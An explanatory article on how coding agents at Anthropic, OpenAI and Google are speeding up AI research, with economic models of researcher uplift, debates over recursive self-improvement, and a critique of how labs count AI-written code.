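# Coding agents and the pace of AI research: how AI-written software may speed up the next AI

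## What coding agents do in AI research, and what the feedback loop is

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects computer code over many steps, with little or no human input between them. The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use coding agents for AI research and development (AI R&D), the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Staff give the agents much of the programming, experiments and repairs that go into the next model. If this speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner. The agents run on the company's best models, so they improve too and may speed up research again. People in the field disagree about how strong this feedback loop is and how long it can continue.

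### From snippets to delegated work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's coding tools changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code by hand, as at any other technology firm. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into a text editor. If the code failed, a person had to notice, paste the error message back into the chat and ask again.

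A coding agent opens a project's files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error and tries again, without a person handling each step. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent built on its Claude models, as a research preview in February 2025. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and the newest agents can hand hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's researchers use that company's agent, Codex, in much the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a growing number of them run four or more agents at once, counting "subagents" started by other agents. When OpenAI released its model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it credited early versions of Codex with speeding up the research behind the model, and many of its staff described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before, according to a statement reproduced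 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026).

The person's remaining work in such a session is mostly planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This last finding matters particularly for AI companies, because few people know more about machine learning, or about the quirks of these models, than the staff who build the models.

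### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, is trained in a long run on a large cluster of chips. Much of the research happens before that run, when researchers test ideas at smaller scale and keep the ones that help. These experiments use the same chips as the training run. Training compute is the computing power used to train the main model, and experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, treats compute as essential to both training and experiments, and estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

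Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the most detailed public breakdown of the work humans do in AI research. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. The tasks it lists for the job closest to AI researcher include some as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI has since sorted its own agents' output into the same six phases.

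Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and chips. Agents do little of this. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August 2026. Agents may be able to make such decisions before they are widely used for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

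The design phase turns a chosen question into research ideas and engineering specifications. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents then proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

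Agents have been used longest for building, which covers code and datasets. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example than programming, from a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. An employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, too many for one person to make by hand. These environments are practice settings where a model learns by trial and error.

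Experiments and training runs also have to finish without crashing. Epoch AI's "run" phase includes monitoring training, maintaining chip clusters and operating the service for users. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take a person two to three days.

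Analysis turns results into something a researcher can act on, as when Anthropic's researchers ask Claude to find out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. Communication is the phase where agents' work least resembles the human job description. The agents in the supervision project shared their findings with one another as they worked, and Epoch AI says that AI systems may never need to write a summary memo if they can pass on what they know in other ways. Some tasks on the list could therefore disappear without any agent learning to do them. Agents are also replacing some conversations between colleagues. OpenAI researchers now take so many technical problems to agents that one support team has stopped holding office hours.

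### The loop and its weak points

Chan and colleagues describe the simplest form of the loop, in which AI systems produce software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which then produce further improvements. In practice the loop has four links, each of which can fail for its own reasons. A better model speeds up coding and experiments, faster experiments yield more improvements, those improvements go into a better next model, and that model becomes a better agent.

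Writing code faster helps only if people can keep up with it. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as agents produced more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computer science that when some parts of a process speed up, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. Agents also need steering. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

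The scarcity of chips and good ideas limits how many improvements come from faster experiments. An agent can write the code for a dozen experiments in the time a person needs for one, but all twelve then queue for the same cluster. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. When experiments are easy to run, people are also tempted to run poor ones. Anthropic reports a surge of ideas, tools and simulations from its staff, far more than the company can pursue, which suggests that choosing well has become both harder and more valuable.

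An improvement that works in a small test must also work at full scale. The supervision result, for example, did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. A good idea also needs evaluations to measure it, infrastructure to test it on large clusters, and someone or something to catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI says that a failure at any part of this process can constrain the entire loop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes in the loop, but his *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives a deeper reason for doubt. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the path to bigger computers, and observes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If progress depends on compute in this way, a company that multiplied its research labour without adding chips would gain less from the loop than it might expect.

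The last link in the loop requires the new model to be better at the research tasks that limit progress, and a model can improve in general without improving at those. Pachocki notes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and judgment about research directions is very hard to quantify. Researchers must also be free to use the new model. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by more than half within a week, though most of the freed computing power moved to other models.

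### Four quantities that people confuse

People often publicly cite a number for one link in the loop as if it measured the strength of the whole loop, so four quantities need separate names.

Coding speed-up is how many times faster a given piece of code gets written with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful research work one person does with AI in the same time. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half reading, thinking and talking, and an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a week. The uplift is then about 1.8. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, considers the extreme case in which the other work is a strict bottleneck. In that case, total code output has a fixed limit however fast the coding becomes, and for this researcher the limit is twice the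 output without AI.

The rate of software progress is how fast better algorithms, data and methods get more capability out of the same training compute. It depends on uplift, the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments, so a team whose members each do twice the work won't necessarily find improvements twice as fast. Some companies track software progress with compute multipliers. Toner and colleagues explain that these compare how much compute models need to reach a fixed training loss, which is a measure of their prediction errors.

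Finally, the pace of AI progress is how fast the capabilities of a company's best models rise from all causes, including larger clusters. The usual way to combine these causes is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. Because software is only one of the causes, doubling the rate of software progress less than doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and software progress makes each unit of it three times as effective (a figure chosen only for illustration). Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If agents double the rate of software progress, two threefold gains fit into one year, and effective compute grows 45-fold. If every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same step in capability, which is a common simplification, the pace of AI progress rises by about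 40%.

OpenAI acknowledges that the overall pace of progress will probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments shown in its own figures, because there are so many potential bottlenecks. A tenfold coding speed-up could make models improve only modestly faster, or much faster if coding was the main bottleneck.

### Full recursive self-improvement

The idea behind the loop is much older than the tools. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage and treats both the explosion and the related modern idea of recursive self-improvement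 as speculative. Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, whereas the present loop started with tools that could barely finish a function. Applying the argument to the present loop therefore requires further premises about the steps in between.

Anthropic and OpenAI define full recursive self-improvement similarly. Anthropic defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, describes AI systems that "independently drive successive generations of increasingly capable AI". Both companies say this is not happening yet. In today's loop, people choose the goals and judge the results. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under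 human direction, including ones that would take a skilled person several days. People at the company still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The term is also used more loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and finds early signs of it in current systems. Three months later, Lehane wrote that similar acceleration "is not recursive self-improvement". The two statements disagree more about what the term means than about the facts. A year earlier, in a blog post reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken a position between the two. He wrote that researchers who use AI to build better AI were seeing a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement,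 and he distinguished this from a system that updates its own code autonomously.

AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) faulted the company for missing this possibility. Epoch AI similarly says that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could begin while people still do part of the research.

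Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed most about whether today's loop is the beginning of such a process. They agreed that frontier companies use their best models to build better ones. Toner and colleagues write that, to some observers, this looks like the early stage of what Good described, which would end in full automation of AI R&D. Others see an ordinary extension of software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. That comparison is partly right, because programming languages also took over work that people used to do by hand, and programmers stayed in charge. But each new generation of models has taken on tasks that the last one could not do, while spreadsheets still do the same kind of work.

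The participants who expected slow progress could answer that the tasks agents master first may be unusually easy to describe and check, in which case quick progress on them only means that agents will get stuck sooner. Those who expected fast progress could explain away contrary evidence just as readily. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, they could blame the software around the model and predict that the problem would soon go away. They were right about that example. By September 2026, Pachocki could list operating computers and graphical interfaces among the things that models do. But those who expected slow progress can accept this result and keep their view, because using a mouse is a task with a clear test of success.

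## How much faster coding speeds up research: the economic models

If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double their output. In general, if coding takes a share β of the researcher's time, output can rise to at most 1/(1−β) times its old level. That limit is 1.5 times if coding takes a third of the week and 4 times if it takes three-quarters.

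This ceiling holds only if research needs code and thought in fixed proportions, the way a pair of shoes needs a left and a right. Usually, one can partly replace the other. A researcher who can't tell which of five designs will train best can spend a day reasoning about it or, if coding is fast, build all five and compare them. The extra code replaces some of the thinking, so output can more than double. Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed and the ceiling applies. The higher σ is, the more a large increase in code raises output.

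### From code output to researcher uplift

In July 2026 Kwa used this approach to work out the implications of a figure published by Anthropic. The company reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa first takes the figure at face value and later discounts it.

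The simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output that needs more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. In this formula σ is exactly 1, and the best split of the week doesn't change when coding gets faster. Kwa also assumes, pessimistically, that AI gives no help with the other work, so N stays where it was. If code output rises by a factor M, researcher uplift U is then

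U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, so eight times the code makes the researcher about 2.83 times as productive.

The result depends heavily on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable when asked, but is substantially uncertain about it. The same formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 if the share was a third, and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa's headline claim, that uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably above 2, therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. Any discount for the quality of the code would raise that threshold.

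The more obvious worry is σ, since nobody has measured how well code substitutes for thought in AI research. Kwa therefore moves to a more general formula in which σ can take any value, the "constant elasticity of substitution" or CES function. If g is the coding speed-up, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way both before and after AI, then

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

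and code output rises by

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic observes g, but M is public, so we can choose a value of σ, find the g that would produce eight times the code, and calculate U. Setting β = 0.5 gives the following results.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
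| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift changes by only about 3% either way between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. But σ matters much more when the calculation starts from coding speed. For a researcher who codes eight times faster, the same equations give an uplift of 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2.

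The difference is that code output also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If σ = 0.5, extra code is of limited use without extra thought, so researchers would cut coding to 17% of the week. If they still produce eight times as much code, they must be coding about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If σ = 2, code replaces thought fairly well, so researchers would raise coding to 83% of the week, and coding only 4.8 times faster would explain the same increase in code. A larger speed-up therefore goes with a lower value for each additional line, and the two effects roughly cancel.

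They cancel this closely partly by luck. Kwa shows that for σ near 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This expression is zero when M equals e², about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. If code output keeps growing, the cancellation will become less exact. With thirty times the code, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2, so it would be hard to estimate uplift from the number of lines alone.

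The table is also relevant to the ceiling. If code and thought came in fixed proportions, a researcher would have no reason to write more than twice the old amount of code, because there would not be enough thinking to go with it, so writing eight times as much would be impossible. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster than before and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. Anthropic could test this by recording how its researchers spend their days. If the share of time spent on coding has hardly changed, σ is close to 1.

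Kwa's second model drops the assumption that every line of code counts the same, because AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts and plots far more than the training code on which an expensive run depends. It splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, treats them as poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of 0.5), and sets the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took half of all coding time before AI, producing eight times as much code requires a speed-up of 22.6 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Low-stakes code then grows from half of all lines to about three-quarters. Because it is worth less, the total value of the code rises about sixfold rather than eightfold, and uplift is 2.49.

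Uplift ranges from 2.33, if 90% of coding time used to go to low-stakes work, to 2.66, if 30% did. Kwa rules out shares above 90% because they would leave too little room for code review and large experiments, and shares below 30% because AI would have to speed up low-stakes code more than 45-fold. The estimate also depends somewhat on how well one kind of code replaces the other. This could change it by up to 11% if the low-stakes share was 90%, but uplift would still be just above 2.

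### What could bring the estimate down

All of this treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to one in 2023. Kwa gives three plausible reasons why it may not be.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's randomised trial with open-source developers in early 2025, ten participants had some tasks on which they could use AI and some on which they could not. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on the tasks with AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it "sketchy", because the sample was tiny and the models are long out of date. Dividing by 1.83 reduces eight times the code to about 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08, which puts the headline claim in doubt.

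Kwa replies by looking at when the growth happened. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code at Anthropic, staff were each producing 2.5 times the baseline amount, and two quarters later they were producing 8 times. The newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so padding can't explain most of the later rise, and Kwa doubts that it inflates the total by more than a factor of about two. The argument is sensible but doesn't help Kwa's case much, because removing a factor of two leaves four times the code, which the simple formula converts to an uplift of exactly 2. Kwa also admits that wordiness may get worse as coding gets faster, because researchers stop having time to read what the agents write.

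Some code works as intended but adds little value. People at METR now generate tools that they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a complete second version of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. An agent may finish such a job more than twenty times faster than a person would (speed uplift), but the value of what the person produces rises far less (value uplift). The CES model already accounts for some of this, because each extra line of code is worth less as the amount of code grows, but the value may fall faster than it does in the model.

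Kwa does put a lower bound on the value of this code. Most people at METR get a speed-up of less than 25x on it. If someone chooses to spend an hour producing it instead of writing core code by hand, the result must be worth at least an hour of handwritten core code. Writing that result by hand would have taken up to 25 hours, so per hour of handwork replaced, it is worth at least 4% as much as core code.

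That floor, like the estimates above it, assumes that people choose well. The models base the value of code on the fact that researchers keep producing it, so if researchers misjudge that value, the models' estimates will be wrong too. Researchers can misjudge it because writing code with an agent is fun, and because merged code is easier to see and count than a good decision. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with the tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic, but accepts that people may now spend more time on code than is good for their research.

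I think eight times as much code means either that code substitutes quite well for thought or that the company's enthusiastic programmers are writing too much code.

The line count is not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Some of the code also goes into Anthropic's commercial products, which brings in customers but doesn't speed up research. Kwa acknowledges that research would gain less if the increase were concentrated in such work.

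Others at METR disagree with Kwa, mostly about how much to trust a single metric. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa changed their mind too much because of one metric. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the rest has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". The simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

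The estimate could also be higher, since AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it makes the other half of the job just 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Small changes in the assumptions can push the figure below 2, so a range of about 1.6 to 3 seems to fit the same evidence better.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

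Researchers who get more done still need chips to test their ideas. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a formula that Ryan Greenblatt set out in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if everyone worked twice as fast and had twice the compute for experiments, software would improve twice as fast. "Labour" here means serial speed, so an uplift of 3 is as useful as every employee doing everything, including meetings, three times faster. Having three times as many employees would help much less, because people have to coordinate and many steps must wait for earlier ones.

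With compute held fixed, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of software progress takes an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and the other third to growth in training compute, which AI labour does not directly speed up. On that split, a software speed-up of 1.77 raises the overall pace by a factor of only ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5. To double the overall pace, software progress must run 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3.

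Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference.

| Exponent on labour | Software speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

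The last two columns are easy to mix up. Anthropic's April statement concerned a doubling of "the overall pace of our AI progress", so on Greenblatt's numbers the right figure to compare with its threshold for declaring a dramatic acceleration is 5.3. Kwa uses 3.5. The higher figure helps explain how Anthropic could have been well short of a doubling in the spring while its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

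Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which its staff had put at about four. Redwood Research objects that an uplift of 40 would do far more than double the pace. For Anthropic to be right, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's range. In a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 8. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's survey may not have measured uplift in this sense, and in April put the real figure at only about 1.55, with low confidence.

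### Working backwards from faster progress

The same formulas can also be used to infer uplift from a measured change in progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

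If better software alone caused the doubling, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. Cotra estimates that it sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measurement. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Under that assumption, labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.

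The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which kept progress roughly steady. After a year at double speed, a company has used up two years' worth of easy ideas but hired only one year's worth of people. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that today's uplift may be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She notes that the figure fits informal estimates from Anthropic's staff.

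The figure of 10 is higher than Kwa's 3.5 partly because the two answer different questions. An uplift of 3.5 doubles software progress, whereas Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, that change alone raises the required uplift to 5.3. Lowering the exponent on labour from 0.55 to 0.5 raises it to 6.3, and assuming that software progress sped up threefold instead of 2.5-fold raises it to 9. The allowance for ideas getting harder to find accounts for the rest.

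Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The update rightly warns that a 1.7-fold pace means much more than 1.7-fold labour productivity, which on Greenblatt's numbers would raise the pace by only about 20%. Even so, starting from 1.7 instead of 2 cuts the necessary uplift from 5.3 to about 3.7, before any allowance for harder ideas. The update also reports that METR would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI labour were responsible for all of that speed-up, the uplift would range from about 2 to about 12.

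Extra compute could lower the figure further. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, a 2.5-fold speedup in software progress would require a labour uplift of only 2.5, compared with 5.3 if compute were fixed. Tadepalli calculates that under this assumption AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Cotra's estimate therefore depends on how much Anthropic increased its researchers' compute beyond the growth that would have happened anyway.

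Kwa's estimate and Cotra's can both be roughly right. Kwa counted only code written in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's figure covers every kind of AI help and applies to the autumn, when staff had newer models. But on Greenblatt's numbers, a researcher uplift of 2.5 would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.4. If the pace doubled by October without much extra compute, then either uplift rose very quickly over the summer or the line count left out much of what AI was already doing.

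Experiment compute can limit how much a whole company speeds up, just as thinking time did in the example at the start of this section. Greenblatt's formula has no such limit, because it lets labour make up for scarce compute indefinitely, and Redwood Research trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. If the elasticity between labour and compute were 0.5 instead of 1, with the same weights, even unlimited labour could speed up software progress by a factor of at most 2.2 and the overall pace by at most 1.8. Labour alone could then not double the overall pace, though it could still speed it up by a factor of 1.7. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views that economists have defended. Davidson adds that compute may still become a bottleneck somewhat later, which Davidson always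 thought was the most plausible version of the bottleneck view.

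## What the laboratories' own records show

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift starts from the eightfold rise in code per person reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Most of what the public knows about the companies' internal records comes from that June 2026 account, a similar one that OpenAI published in September, and scattered statements from Google. The companies decided what to count and what to release, so it matters how they counted.

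### How Anthropic counts its code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. It also reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Merging means adding a change to the shared version of a project, usually after a review, so both figures leave out scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

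The company calculates the share by dividing the merged lines it can trace to Claude by all merged lines. It considers the result conservative because its tracing system misses some of Claude's work and the other lines include automatically generated files. The two figures together support this. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. Engineers who now leave most of the typing to Claude are surely not writing 60% more by hand than they did in 2024, so much of that remainder must be automatically generated files or untraced work by Claude.

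Anthropic measures the volume of code by dividing merged lines by the number of active contributors. In its chart, anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months counts as active. Kwa (2026) points out that the average would fall if salespeople started coding and wrote less than the engineers. It would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this unlikely. Anthropic also refers sometimes to engineers "on average" and sometimes to "the typical engineer". The average can be very different from the typical engineer's output if a few people run dozens of agents and everyone else runs one or two. Kwa treats the figure as an average.

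Anthropic is also inconsistent about the baseline period, though this doesn't change the result much. Its introduction compares 2026 with 2021–2025 and its main text with 2024, while Kwa takes the baseline to be 2021–2024. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote "before 2025". Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same result. Output rose in 2025, reaching 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter. But even if engineers had worked at that rate all year, the average for 2021–2025 would be only about 1.3 times the old level, and the eightfold rise would shrink to about sixfold.

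The most convincing part of the record is the four years in which code per engineer stayed flat while Anthropic released three generations of Claude. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models began to work alone for longer. This close timing makes it hard to doubt that agents caused most of the extra code.

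Anthropic calls the figure an overstatement because it measures quantity over quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward anyone for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them. But line counts were a poor measure even before agents. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has done better work than a colleague who does the reverse, yet has written a tenth as many lines. When people typed all their code, its length was a rough guide to its value, since few would spend a week on code that nobody wanted. Agents have removed much of that effort, so length is now a weaker guide. According to one of Anthropic's footnotes, GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, though few people would claim that the output of useful software is growing as fast.

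### The dispute over "90% of code"

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles left out this qualification.

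Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes Amodei's statement that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, drawing on his public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood believed that AI wrote 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but about 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if all useful code is counted, including scripts that run once. Amodei may have meant this broader measure, but most people would have thought he meant merged code.

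Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of Amodei's prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after he made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. That guess has held up fairly well. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic could trace more than 80% of merged lines of code to Claude, and the true share may well have been 90%.

People still confuse different measures of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes. The company's leaders now put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while the measured share of merged code is above 80%. The Decoder used the first figure in a headline and the second in the article below it. Individual engineers give even higher figures. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, announced that he had written no code himself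 for more than two months. But as head of the product, he is far from a typical user.

The share of code that AI writes does not determine how much more productive engineers are. If people write as much by hand as before and AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 90% and the total is ten times larger. If AI instead writes nine-tenths of the lines that people would have typed anyway, its share is still 90% but the total is unchanged. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100%. At Anthropic, code per engineer more than tripled after AI was already writing most of it. Estimates of the productivity gain therefore rest on further assumptions. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that developers remain responsible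 for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain.

AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer relevant, and that the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

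Google's percentages were hard to interpret even before that. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the company in some cases ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews, which gives staff a reason to use the tools whether or not they help. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes employees joking that the AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. The jokes don't show how common that experience is, but the percentage could be high even if it were common.

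The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Pichai also cited a complex code migration, which agents and engineers completed six times faster than a year earlier. But AI was already writing at least a quarter of Google's new code a year earlier, so this compares newer tools with older ones and doesn't show how long the job would take without AI. Moving code from one system to another is also much more mechanical than research.

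Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026. Semafor describes the company as aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of the year. Engineers can meet such a target by using AI for everything, whether or not it helps.

### OpenAI's figures on agent use

OpenAI reports more about how much its agents run than about lines of code. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day. Inference is the computing that a finished model needs to produce its output. The figure in late March was $14, by the investor Tunguz's reading of OpenAI's chart. OpenAI values the usage at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own cost is probably lower, although Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including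 managers and people who build infrastructure.

Use is very uneven. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day, so the top tenth of the organisation uses more than twice as much as the bottom half. In separate data on Codex, OpenAI reports that by June the top 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Totals and averages therefore mostly reflect the heaviest users. If use is similarly uneven at Anthropic, its average of eight times the code may be well above the figure for the median engineer.

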